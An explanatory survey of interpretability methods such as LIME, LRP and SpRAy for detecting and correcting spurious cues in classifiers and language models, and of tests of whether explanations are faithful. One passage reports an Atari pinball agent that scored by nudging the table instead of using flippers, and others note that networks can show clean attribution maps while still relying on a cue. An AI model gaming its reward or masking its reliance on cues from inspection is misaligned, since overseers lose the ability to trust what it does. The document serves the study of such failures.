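A single heatmap can suggest that a model relies on a spurious cue, but confirming this and removing the cue takes more work. Practitioners usually explain many predictions, group similar explanations, and form a hypothesis about what each group has in common. They then add the suspected cue to some inputs, remove it from others, and run the model again. If the outputs change as the hypothesis predicts, they correct the data or the model and repeat the edits to check whether the correction worked.

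Editing the input is useful because it shows directly how the model responds, while an explanation depends on choices such as the LRP rule or the LIME baseline.

Someone who knows the task also has to decide whether the cue is improper. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model, intended to prioritise care for pneumonia patients, that learned that asthma lowered the risk of readmission to hospital. The hospital's records showed this pattern because patients with asthma had received better care. The pattern is sound for predicting readmissions under the same care but dangerous for deciding who can manage with less care, and an attribution that marks "asthma" looks the same in both cases.

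### Choosing which explanations to read

Nobody has time to read thousands of explanations, so Ribeiro and colleagues added a procedure to LIME, called submodular pick, that selects a small and varied set. Let $W_{ij}$ be the size of word $j$'s coefficient in the explanation of document $i$. The importance of a word, and the coverage of a set $V$ of documents, are

$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}},\qquad c(V)=\sum_{j}\mathbb 1\big[\text{some } i\in V \text{ has } W_{ij}>0\big]\,I_j.$$

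The program repeatedly adds the document that increases coverage most. Suppose LIME explains two messages by the words "posting" and "host" and a third by "church", all with coefficients of 1. "Posting" and "host" each have an importance of about 1.41, and "church" has an importance of 1. The program first picks one of the first two messages, which brings coverage to about 2.83. The other would add nothing, so the program picks the third message next.

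This works for text because the same word recurs across documents. Image patches do not recur across images in the same way, and Ribeiro and colleagues left the procedure for images to future work.

### Lay users and the newsgroup classifier

The LIME user studies on text used posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of old online discussions, and the task was to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. A known flaw of the collection is that message headers and authors' names predict the newsgroup very well but are useless elsewhere. A classifier trained on the original posts reached 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts, while one trained after the experimenters had removed many of these features by hand reached 88.6%. On 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, the first classifier reached 57.3% and the second 69.0%, so choosing by held-out accuracy would have selected the one that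 did worse on the web pages.

Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them which of the two classifiers would do better in the real world. The participants knew the basics of religion but were not machine-learning experts. Each saw explanations from both classifiers side by side for six documents, with six words per explanation. Each combination of explanation method and way of choosing documents had 100 participants. Most participants chose the better classifier under every combination, and they did best with LIME and submodular pick. The rival method, which removed the most influential words one after another, also did well, so the result supports showing people influential words more than it supports LIME's regression.

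Another experiment tested whether such people could improve the worse classifier. Ten participants each read ten explanations, each containing ten words, and marked the words that should not count. The experimenters deleted those words from the training data and trained a new classifier for each participant. Five new people then cleaned each of the ten classifiers, which produced 50 new ones, and a third round produced 250. None of the participants saw the web pages or knew they existed, yet average accuracy on those pages improved. A round took each participant 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier required just under 11 minutes of human work.

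With submodular pick, participants removed about 200 words along each path, compared with 157 when the program chose documents at random. At least half of the participants selected 174 of the 200, and all of them selected 68. It is easy to agree on a word like "host" in a debate about God, but it would be harder to agree on a word that is only sometimes proper evidence. Deleting such a word from the vocabulary also removes its proper uses.

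### What students saw in the husky explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues used the husky classifier to test more directly whether people notice a cue. They had made it bad on purpose, so they knew what was wrong with it. They showed ten photographs with the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were on a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

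| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether a student had identified the snow. The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and some students might have spotted the snow on a second look. Snow was also an easy cue to recognise, because it was confined to a few patches and easy to name. The study shows that LIME can help trained people recognise a cue of this kind, but not how often they would find one that nobody had planted.

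### The source tag on the horse photographs

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used LRP to find a cue that nobody had planted. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. Researchers now use the name for models that give correct answers for similarly wrong reasons.

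They compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network pretrained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The other was an older kind of model, a Fisher vector classifier, which summarises small local patterns in an image and feeds the summary to a linear model. LRP can also be extended to such models. The two classifiers recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.6 out of 100 for the deep network and 80.5 for the Fisher vector classifier.

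In the heatmaps, the deep network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay mostly in the lower left corner, on a line of text naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the benchmark's horse photographs had such a tag, and researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then erased the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer detected the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture "horse". Across the test set, that classifier detected a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones.

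Splitting a test set in this way is weaker evidence than editing the images. Both classifiers also did better on horse photographs with show-jumping hurdles, but the deep network may not have used the hurdles. Its LRP maps marked the jumping horse and the rider's knees, and only the Fisher vector maps marked the hurdle. The deep network may have done better because horses in mid-jump are large, upright and easy to see. Erasing the hurdles would have given stronger evidence than the maps of whether each classifier relied on them.

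To measure how much a classifier relied on the background without reading every map, Lapuschkin and colleagues used annotators' boxes around the objects. They divided the average positive relevance per pixel outside the boxes by the average inside. A high ratio suggests that the classifier relies on context. The Fisher vector classifier had high ratios for boats, which it recognised by the water at the bottom of the picture. Where a boat hid the water, the maps showed the boat as evidence against the label "boat". The classifier also labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

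### Grouping heatmaps with SpRAy

The horse tag was found by reading heatmaps one by one, but this doesn't scale to large collections. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the same paper, groups heatmaps automatically. It computes an LRP heatmap for every image of a class and shrinks each one, for example to 20 by 20 values. It then links each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, the heatmaps most similar to it, and looks for groups with many links inside and few between them.

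The number of groups comes from the eigenvalues of a matrix. Let $w_{ij}$ be the strength of the link between maps $i$ and $j$, let $W$ hold these strengths, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of each map's total link strength. The matrix is $L=D-W$, and the number of its eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups. Take four maps in which A is linked to B and C to D, each with strength 1. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. A weak link of 0.1 between B and C changes them to 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.1. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump after the second still reveals two groups. In real data SpRAy looks for such a jump, and a person inspects the groups. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of $L$, so that they could compare classes of different sizes.)

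The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse photographs fell into four groups: horse and rider, a tag on upright photographs, a tag on wide photographs, and hurdles with other riding equipment. Clustering the photographs themselves did not separate out the tag, which covers few pixels. But the tag receives much of the relevance, so it dominates the comparison between heatmaps.

SpRAy also revealed that the deep network used padding at the image border as a cue for aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this when they looked through the network's heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square inputs, so the preparation software filled the missing strips by repeating the pixels at the photograph's edge. For an aeroplane in a clear sky, this produced smooth blue bands above and below the photograph. One small group of aeroplane heatmaps had strong relevance in those bands.

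Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the hypothesis by changing how the strips were filled or cropping the images to a square. For aeroplane photographs, mirrored image content, random colours, sky blue, random noise and cropping all lowered the average "aeroplane" score compared with repeated pixels. Noise lowered it most and sky blue least. The drop under noise could mean only that the network handles unfamiliar borders badly. The test on photographs without aeroplanes is stronger evidence, because a smooth border of a suitable colour raised the "aeroplane" score, while noise, mirroring and cropping lowered it. The effect was stronger for strips at the top and bottom than at the sides. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplane itself, so the cue did little harm on the benchmark, but the researchers warn that a camera pointed at an empty sky might produce many false alarms.

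SpRAy finds cues that recur in roughly the same place and leave a similar pattern of relevance. A cue that changes position from image to image, or that overlaps the object, may not form a group. A group also does not necessarily indicate a fault, as the group of horses with riders shows.

### An agent that played without flippers

An unwanted strategy can arise without a flaw in the data. Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a network that had learned to play the Atari game Video Pinball from the screen and the score, and that outscored human players. LRP assigned relevance to the ball and certain scoring switches, but none to the flippers, the paddles that human players use to keep the ball on the table.

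The agent steered the ball entirely by nudging the table. It sent the ball through one switch four times to earn an extra ball, then moved it to another switch to score repeatedly. It nudged just gently enough to avoid the game's penalty for tilting. A viewer can see the nudging but would need to watch many games to conclude from play alone that the flippers never matter.

The source tag would stop predicting horses in photographs from another website, but nudging the table does win the game as programmed. Changing the training images would therefore not help with the pinball agent. If the designers want it to use the flippers, they have to change the tilt penalty or the reward.

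### Failures of language models

The search for unwanted cues in language models usually begins with a wrong answer. Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP on failures from four public benchmarks to explain why the model ranked the wrong token above a better one. Four other language models each proposed the first token at which the answer went wrong, and people checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed. As described earlier, Tan and colleagues then needed an alternative token that corrected the answer.

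| Benchmark | Task | Model | Failures | Share with a usable token pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent, with long inputs | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% |

The study excluded most failures before trying to explain them. On IFEval and GAIA2, about two thirds were excluded because no single replacement token led to a correct answer. The findings therefore concern mistakes that replacing one token can fix, made by models far smaller than today's leading ones.

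When a pair existed, two annotators looked for a visible fault in the heatmap. If they found none, they examined a graph of how relevance moved between tokens from layer to layer. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the heatmap alone was enough in most cases. The most common pattern on all four benchmarks was too little weight on a relevant token. For example, Qwen3-0.6B was asked for a Shakespearean travel plan without commas, but it wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma in this model, although it did in the larger Qwen3-4B.

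Too much weight on an irrelevant token was also common, especially in coding and agent tasks. In one coding problem, the function had to work whichever of its two arguments was larger, so the loop should have started from the smaller one. The model started it from the first argument instead, and the heatmap showed high relevance for an irrelevant "(a" in the prompt.

Annotators need an idea of how much a token should count before they can call it underweighted, and they did not always agree on this. Before they discussed their definitions, they agreed on the failure pattern in 39% to 58% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Afterwards, they agreed on 83% of 24 coding cases.

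Many mathematics errors remained unexplained even with the graph. Annotators named a failure pattern only for cases they could explain. In their first round, only 5 of 16 mathematics cases reached that stage, compared with 18 of 21 on IFEval. In one unexplained case, the model had to continue the decimal expansion of $1.0175^{20}\approx1.4$ and wrote 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. A heatmap can show that the digits of the problem mattered, but it doesn't show how the network combined them, which is where the error lies. Tan and colleagues suggest tracing individual neurons instead of whole tokens.

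They also checked the heatmaps by masking tokens, starting with the most relevant, until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. Across 60 failures, this took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with plain gradients. Both LRP methods succeeded every time, but the new preferred token did not have to be correct, and they did not compare the methods with masking tokens at random. Masking is also better suited to tokens the model overweights than to tokens it neglects. For the ignored comma rule, a more natural edit would be to repeat or move the instruction and see whether the comma disappears.

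Larger Qwen3 models corrected most of the small model's IFEval failures, and relevance scores across the instruction, the request and the answer so far shifted towards favouring the correct token. Tan and colleagues take this, along with a similar comparison of Olmo checkpoints, as evidence of genuine improvement. Some of the shift is automatic, though, because the scores divide up the difference between two logits and tend to change sign when that difference does. The change on the instruction tokens is more informative, since their relevance did not favour the correct token in the smallest model but clearly did in the larger ones.

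### Correcting the data or the network

Once the edits have confirmed that the model uses a cue, the simplest correction is to delete the affected examples and train again. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, point out that this also discards useful training data, since a tagged horse photograph still shows a horse. The loss matters most when data are scarce, and retraining a large model from scratch may cost too much.

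They propose two alternatives, together called Class Artifact Compensation. Both use an extended version of SpRAy to find the cue, and then model how the network represents it. One way to build that model is to fit a linear classifier that separates images with the cue from images without it, based on their activations at some layer. The classifier's weights give the direction in which the activations move when the cue is present.

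One alternative is to add the cue to images of every class and then continue training, so that the cue stops being informative. Suppose 100 of 2,000 photographs show horses, and 20 of those, but no other photographs, carry a tag. If the tag is added to a fifth of the other 1,900 photographs, 400 photographs have it, and 20 of them (5%) show horses. This is the same as the share of horses overall, so the tag no longer helps the network to lower its loss.

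The other alternative needs little or no training. It inserts a layer that suppresses activations along the cue's direction and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. In the simplest case, if the direction is $(1,0)$, an activation of $(3,2)$ becomes $(0,2)$. The layer also removes anything useful that the network represents along that direction. Anders and colleagues report that their methods significantly reduced reliance on the cues when applied to ImageNet, photographs of faces and images of skin lesions.

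Such natural cues are harder to find than backdoors, triggers that an attacker plants in mislabelled training images. A backdoor has to override the evidence for the correct class, whereas a source tag appears alongside a real horse, so it needs only a modest influence on the output.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross and colleagues correct the model by putting the explanation into the training objective. A person marks the features that should not matter in a matrix $A$, with $A_{nd}=1$ if feature $d$ is irrelevant for example $n$. Training then minimises

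$$\underbrace{-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}}+\lambda_1\underbrace{\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}}+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2,$$

where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_i$ are the weights. The middle term is large when a small change in a forbidden feature would change the probabilities. It uses plain gradients instead of LRP or LIME scores, mainly for speed. On images of digits, LIME took 1.54 seconds per explanation and a gradient took 0.000045 seconds, and training needs explanations for every batch of examples.

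With two classes, the inner slope is $(1-2p)r$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the first class and $r$ is the rate at which the first class's logit minus the second's changes with the feature. If $p=0.9$ and $r=2$, the slope is −1.6 and the penalty is 2.56. At $p=0.5$ the penalty is zero however large $r$ is, so the penalty comes mostly from confident predictions.

Choosing $\lambda_1$ by accuracy on validation data doesn't work when those data contain the same cue, because a model that stops using the cue scores worse on them. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equally large. In their test, a value off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a far larger value the model did no better than guessing.

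Their main test, Decoy MNIST, used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square encoded the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, a network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. With the penalty and the squares marked as irrelevant, its test accuracy matched the 96% that the same design achieves on ordinary digits. Another dataset combined breast-cancer measurements with irrelevant measurements of iris flowers. When the experimenters removed the flower data from the test set, the unpenalised network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81%, while the penalised network's accuracy barely changed.

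These corrections needed marks on every training example, but marking only some of them can be enough. On tiny images with two possible rules, the network always learned the rule about the corners. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 examples (5% of the data) made it switch to the other rule. When every training batch included some marked examples, 50 marked examples were enough.

If nobody knows which cue the model should not use, Ross and colleagues train a model, mark the features with the largest gradients as forbidden, train another model, and repeat. An expert then chooses among models that reach similar accuracy for different reasons. On Decoy MNIST, the first retraining restored normal accuracy, although models from later rounds sometimes used the grey squares again.

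Anders and colleagues describe two later methods that change the kind of feedback. In explanatory interactive learning, a person looks at explanations during training, and the program adds copies of the affected examples with the cue replaced by noise or another pattern. Contextual decomposition explanation penalisation still uses a penalty but computes the explanation with a method other than gradients.

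LRP can also guide training without anyone naming a cue. *CHALLENGER* (Tomani and Cremers, 2022) uses LRP maps to pick the most or least relevant features of each image, then raises or lowers their values in half of every training batch. With only 30 training digits, this brought accuracy to 71%, more than 1.5 times that of ordinary training. The method makes a network learn more varied features from little data, but it does not distinguish a horse from a source tag, so someone still has to decide which features are improper.

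### When only the heatmap improves

A penalty on explanations rewards the network for a clean explanation, and a network can have one while still using the cue. Let $s$ be 1 if a photograph has a source tag and 0 if it does not, and suppose the tag adds

$$g(s)=5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-0.4)-5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-0.6)$$

to the logit for "horse". This is 0 without the tag and 1 with it. Between 0.4 and 0.6 the function climbs steeply, but at 0 and at 1, the only values in the training data, it is flat. The gradient penalty on $s$ is therefore exactly zero. The basic LRP rule, with biases in the denominators, gives the tag a relevance of zero as well, because it equals gradient times input. Removing the tag still lowers the logit by 1.

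Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can vanish far from the decision boundary. Anders and colleagues caution more generally that adding an explanation term to the loss cannot guarantee that the network has changed how it uses its inputs. Other researchers had already shown that one can alter a network to produce almost any attribution maps while keeping its predictions the same. The marks a person makes can also be incomplete. If a website's photographs have both a tag and a typical colour tone, and the person marks only the tag, penalising the tag may make the network rely on the tone instead.

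The Decoy MNIST result is convincing without a heatmap because the shade of the square no longer indicated the digit in the test images, so a network that still used the shade would have kept making mistakes. The equivalent test for the corrected horse classifier is to paste the tag onto cars, erase it from horses, and count how many predicted labels change.

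## Checking whether an explanation is faithful

The source tag in the last example got a relevance of zero but still changed the output. The error was easy to see because the function was known exactly. For an ordinary network, nobody has the correct attribution to compare with, so researchers check explanations indirectly. They delete the features an explanation ranks highest, train a network to rely on a cue they already know, or scramble the network's weights and see whether the explanation changes.

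Madsen and colleagues (2026) split faithfulness into two conditions that help in judging these checks. "Agreement" means that the scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how changing the input affects the output. "Validity" means that the model was trained on inputs with that kind of change. Testing agreement requires changing the input, but the most convenient changes, such as greying out pixels, are usually not valid.

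### Deleting the highest-scoring features

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned deletion into a general test. They divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the squares by their heatmap scores. Starting with the highest, they filled one square after another with random colours and recorded the network's score for its original prediction. If the ranking is good, the score should fall quickly. They summarise the fall by the average drop,

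$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\big),$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements and $L$ is their total number, and then average the result over all images.

In the two-input network, removing $x_1$ first takes the output from 4 to 2 to 0, an average drop of 2. Removing $x_2$ first takes it from 4 to 3 to 0, an average drop of 1.67. An explanation that ranks $x_1$ first therefore does better on this test. The test uses only the order of the scores, so basic LRP's $(3,1)$, LIME's $(2.5,1.5)$ and an absurd $(100,1)$ all get the same result. A good result supports the claim that one region matters more than another, but not that it matters three times as much.

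Samek and colleagues ran the test on 5,040 images from each of three collections, replacing about 16% of each image. LRP came first, with the epsilon rule slightly ahead of the alpha-beta rule, followed by an older backward method called deconvolution and then plain gradients. On one collection, gradients did worse than a random order. Several members of the team had invented LRP, though they did not tune its original settings.

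Deletion can misjudge a feature when another feature can take its place. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an OR function, which outputs 1 if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is present and 0 if both are missing. The function ignores a third feature, $x_3$, and all three are present at the start.

| Order of removal | Output after each removal | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
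| $x_1$, $x_3$, $x_2$ | 1, 1, 0 | 0.25 |
| $x_3$, $x_1$, $x_2$ | 1, 1, 0 | 0.25 |

The last two orders get the same score, although one starts with a feature the function uses and the other with a feature it ignores. Removing $x_1$ first changes nothing, so $x_1$ looks useless. We can correct this by running the procedure in reverse, starting with no features and adding them one at a time. Adding $x_1$ first raises the output from 0 to 1, while adding $x_3$ first leaves it at 0. Photographs often contain features that can substitute for each other, such as a wolf's two ears, so it is worth testing in both directions.

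The size of the deleted pieces matters too. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey patches of different sizes, and only the larger patches produced a map centred on the main subject.

### Retraining after deletion

As with LIME's greyed-out patches, the score may fall only because the damaged image differs from the images the network was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a trained network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the information needed for the task was still in the pictures.

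Hooker and colleagues' remedy is to remove and retrain (ROAR). The experimenter computes an explanation for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the pixels were essential, the new network should do badly too. They showed the benefit of retraining on an artificial dataset in which 4 of the 16 features were informative, removing features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as though the ranking were good. With retraining, it stayed level until all the useless features, 75% of the total, were gone.

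Hooker and colleagues then applied ROAR to three collections of photographs, training five networks for each method and each amount of deletion. Three common methods did no better than a random choice of pixels or an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. These were plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation (a gradient variant that discards negative signals on the way back) and Integrated Gradients (which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input). SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from many noisy copies of the image, did far better. The study did not test LRP or LIME, so its results don't show how well either would do.

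Retraining has its own problem, because the network being tested is no longer the one being explained. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that uses only $x_1$, although $x_2$ predicts the label equally well. When $x_1$ is removed, the retrained model uses $x_2$ and is just as accurate, so an explanation that correctly marked $x_1$ as important fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until the last redundant feature is removed, so they test several amounts of deletion.

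*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. If an explanation marks exactly the bird, for instance, deleting those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. Smoothing a map can also improve its ROAR result. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), it brought one method level with two slightly better competitors. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps, both in ROAR and in a related benchmark called ROAD, probably because a network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours but can't guess a whole missing patch.

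ROAR is therefore better suited to finding where a dataset holds useful information than to finding which part of it a particular network uses.

### Planting a cue and looking for it

Zhou and colleagues made up for the lack of known correct explanations by building a dataset in which only one cue predicts the label. They took photographs of two easily confused bird species and assigned each photograph a new label by coin toss. The species then doesn't predict the label, so no classifier can have an expected accuracy above 50%. They then added an artefact, such as a watermark, to every photograph with a positive label. A network that classifies 95% of new photographs correctly must be using the artefact. More generally, if they keep each original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, a classifier that ignores the artefact has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r,1-r)$.

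Scrambling the labels makes the benchmark's correct answers reliable. In an earlier benchmark, dogs always appeared on one background and birds on another, and a correct map was supposed to mark only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on that dataset and found that it reached high accuracy from either the animal or the background alone, so there was no basis for judging a map incorrect because it marked the animal.

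The researchers trained 100 image networks, each on a random pair of similar species with one of five artefacts: blur, a brightness change, a hue shift, pixel noise or a watermark. Seventy per cent of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these networks, the researchers computed the share of total attribution, ignoring signs, that fell inside the region the artefact could alter. That share should be close to 100%.

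The five methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies), GradCAM (a coarse map from the last convolutional layer), LIME and SHAP. None consistently put close to 100% of its attribution in the region. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. A random map would average 40%, so SHAP was only about halfway between random and perfect. Its success also depended strongly on the type of artefact.

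The methods were often worse at detecting a missing watermark than a present one. If a network calls a photograph negative because the corner is empty, a correct map marks the empty corner. Greying out part of an image, as LIME does, can hide a watermark but can't create one in an empty corner. The basic LRP rule also can't mark an empty corner whose pixels all have the value 0, because it gives those pixels no relevance. An explanation therefore deserves more suspicion when the network finds no disease than when it finds disease.

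In another 100 runs, Zhou and colleagues varied how visible the artefacts were. Only SHAP improved consistently as the artefacts became more visible, and only on watermarks. No method reliably found the faint artefacts, which people are most likely to miss on their own.

A similar experiment on beer reviews tested attention weights, which people often read as explanations. The labels were random, and the only clue to them was that every article in a positive review was "the" and every article in a negative one was "a". The model exceeded 97% accuracy, but the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention.

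These experiments did not include LRP, although the same design would work for it. The CLEVR-XAI benchmark includes LRP and measures how much relevance falls on image regions that count as the correct explanation. This test is useful only if there is good reason to believe that the network relies on those regions. Samek and colleagues warn that a heatmap is not an outline of the object, because context or a missing stroke may have decided the classification.

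Tests with planted cues provide the strongest evidence of all these tests, but only about the network in which the cues were planted. A method that finds a watermark may still miss a shift in hue, and other unwanted cues may be unlike either one.

### Scrambling the weights

Whatever a network has learned is in its weights, so an explanation that stays the same when the weights change can't be describing what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

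The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed when the network's weights were random, as they should. Those from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed and looked much like the output of an edge detector. In the gradient times input map of a bird, the outline stayed visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, because multiplying by the input copies the picture into the map. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately. Someone who displays only the size of the scores could mistake a map from a network with random weights for a sensible explanation.

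Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP directly. Their result for gradient times input also applies to LRP's basic rule on ReLU networks, where the two calculations are the same. It is no evidence either way about the LRP rules that favour positive contributions.

### Why positive-only rules lose the later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, supplied the argument for those rules. As described earlier, a backward pass that uses the positive-contributions rule in every layer settles into one fixed pattern. The two-input network shows why. Under this rule, $h_1$ passes a third of its relevance to $x_1$ and two thirds to $x_2$, while $h_2$ passes everything to $x_1$. Written as a matrix with one column per hidden neuron, the shares are

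$$Z^+=\begin{pmatrix}1/3&1\\2/3&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

In a deeper network, many layers in a row might divide relevance in these proportions. We can place one unit of relevance on the first neuron at the top, as if explaining one class, and then repeat the calculation with the unit on the second neuron. After one layer the two results are $(0.33,0.67)$ and $(1,0)$. After two layers they are $(0.78,0.22)$ and $(0.33,0.67)$. The gap shrinks by a third with every layer, and after ten layers it is about 0.02. By then both maps are close to $(0.6,0.4)$, so they barely depend on which class is being explained.

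This happens because the shares are never negative. Each column of the product of two such matrices is a weighted average of the columns of the first, so it lies between them. With every further layer, the columns move closer together. Once they all point in the same direction, the matrix has rank one, so it turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same pattern, and the later layers affect only which multiple it is.

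Sixt and colleagues prove this for any convergent sequence of non-negative matrices, excluding cases such as columns that don't overlap. Convolutional layers converge more slowly because neurons that cover distant parts of an image share no inputs.

Negative shares prevent the convergence. Under the basic rule, $h_2$ passes on shares of 2 and −1, and the gap between the two results grows by a factor of 5/3 per layer, reaching about 165 after ten layers. This growth preserves the information about the class, but it can also amplify small differences between neurons into noise.

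Sixt and colleagues then measured the effect on 200 ImageNet photographs with two standard image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They started the backward pass from pairs of random relevance vectors and measured how closely the results lined up. They also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. For one photograph, the positive-contributions maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. They suggest that such failures are easy to miss because most benchmark images contain only one object.

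| LRP setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Basic rule | No convergence |
| Positive contributions ($\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$) | Fastest convergence among the LRP settings, and nearly the same map for every class |
| $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ | Still converges |
| $\alpha=5$, $\beta=4$ | Weaker convergence on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 |
| Basic rule in the dense layers, alpha-beta in the convolutional ones | On VGG-16, later layers only rescale regions of the map; on ResNet-50, the problem remains |

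They did not test the gamma rule, which keeps some negative contributions. Their theorem doesn't apply to it directly, though a large $\gamma$ makes it behave like the positive-contributions rule. LIME and SHAP avoid the problem because they don't pass relevance backward through the layers.

### The reply to the randomisation tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), some of whom had helped invent LRP, defended it against part of this criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Guided Backpropagation and LRP do poorly when methods are judged by how much their maps change under random weights. But when the researchers covered the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred patches, Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

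One criticism of the randomisation test is that noise does well on it. The usual measure of similarity between two maps, SSIM, depends on how their pixels vary together. Two maps of random noise don't vary together at all, so they count as very different and score very well while explaining nothing. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives them an undeserved advantage on the test.

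The other reason is that randomising the top of a network leaves much of it unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of smooth water, no weights above them can make the water affect the output, and a faithful map should leave it blank before and after randomisation. Neurons with large activations also tend to keep a large influence under random weights. In a ResNet, skip connections carry activations past each block of layers unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, its logits stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should also have stayed similar.

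Their examples used mixed LRP rules. VGG-16 had the gamma rule in its convolutional layers and the basic rule in its dense ones, while ResNet-34 had the alpha-beta rule with epsilon. They conclude that the test can show whether a method responds to the weights at all, but should not be used to rank methods that pass.

That is convincing about ranking, but it doesn't justify the positive-contributions rule, because comparing the maps for two classes doesn't change the network's weights. Some overlap between the cat map and the dog map is legitimate, since the lower layers ignore the same patches of the image for every class. Nearly identical maps are much harder to defend when the photograph contains evidence for one class that doesn't support the other.

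Results also depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed the sanity checks in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), where images contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes reading the maps from modified backward rules as pictures of the input information the network uses rather than as scores for the pixels. On that reading, such a map could help locate evidence but be a poor guide to how much that evidence matters.

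### Disagreement between methods

Two methods often give different scores for the same prediction even though neither contains an error, as LRP and LIME did for the two-input network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many apparent failures to an unstated choice, such as the baseline, the distribution of altered inputs or the backward rule. When methods disagree, it makes sense to look for such a choice first rather than average the maps, which would combine scores that measure different things.

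Agreement between methods can also mislead. Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference input, also gives the same maps as basic LRP and gradient times input on ReLU networks without biases if the reference is zero. Matching maps from these three methods are therefore only one piece of evidence in that case.

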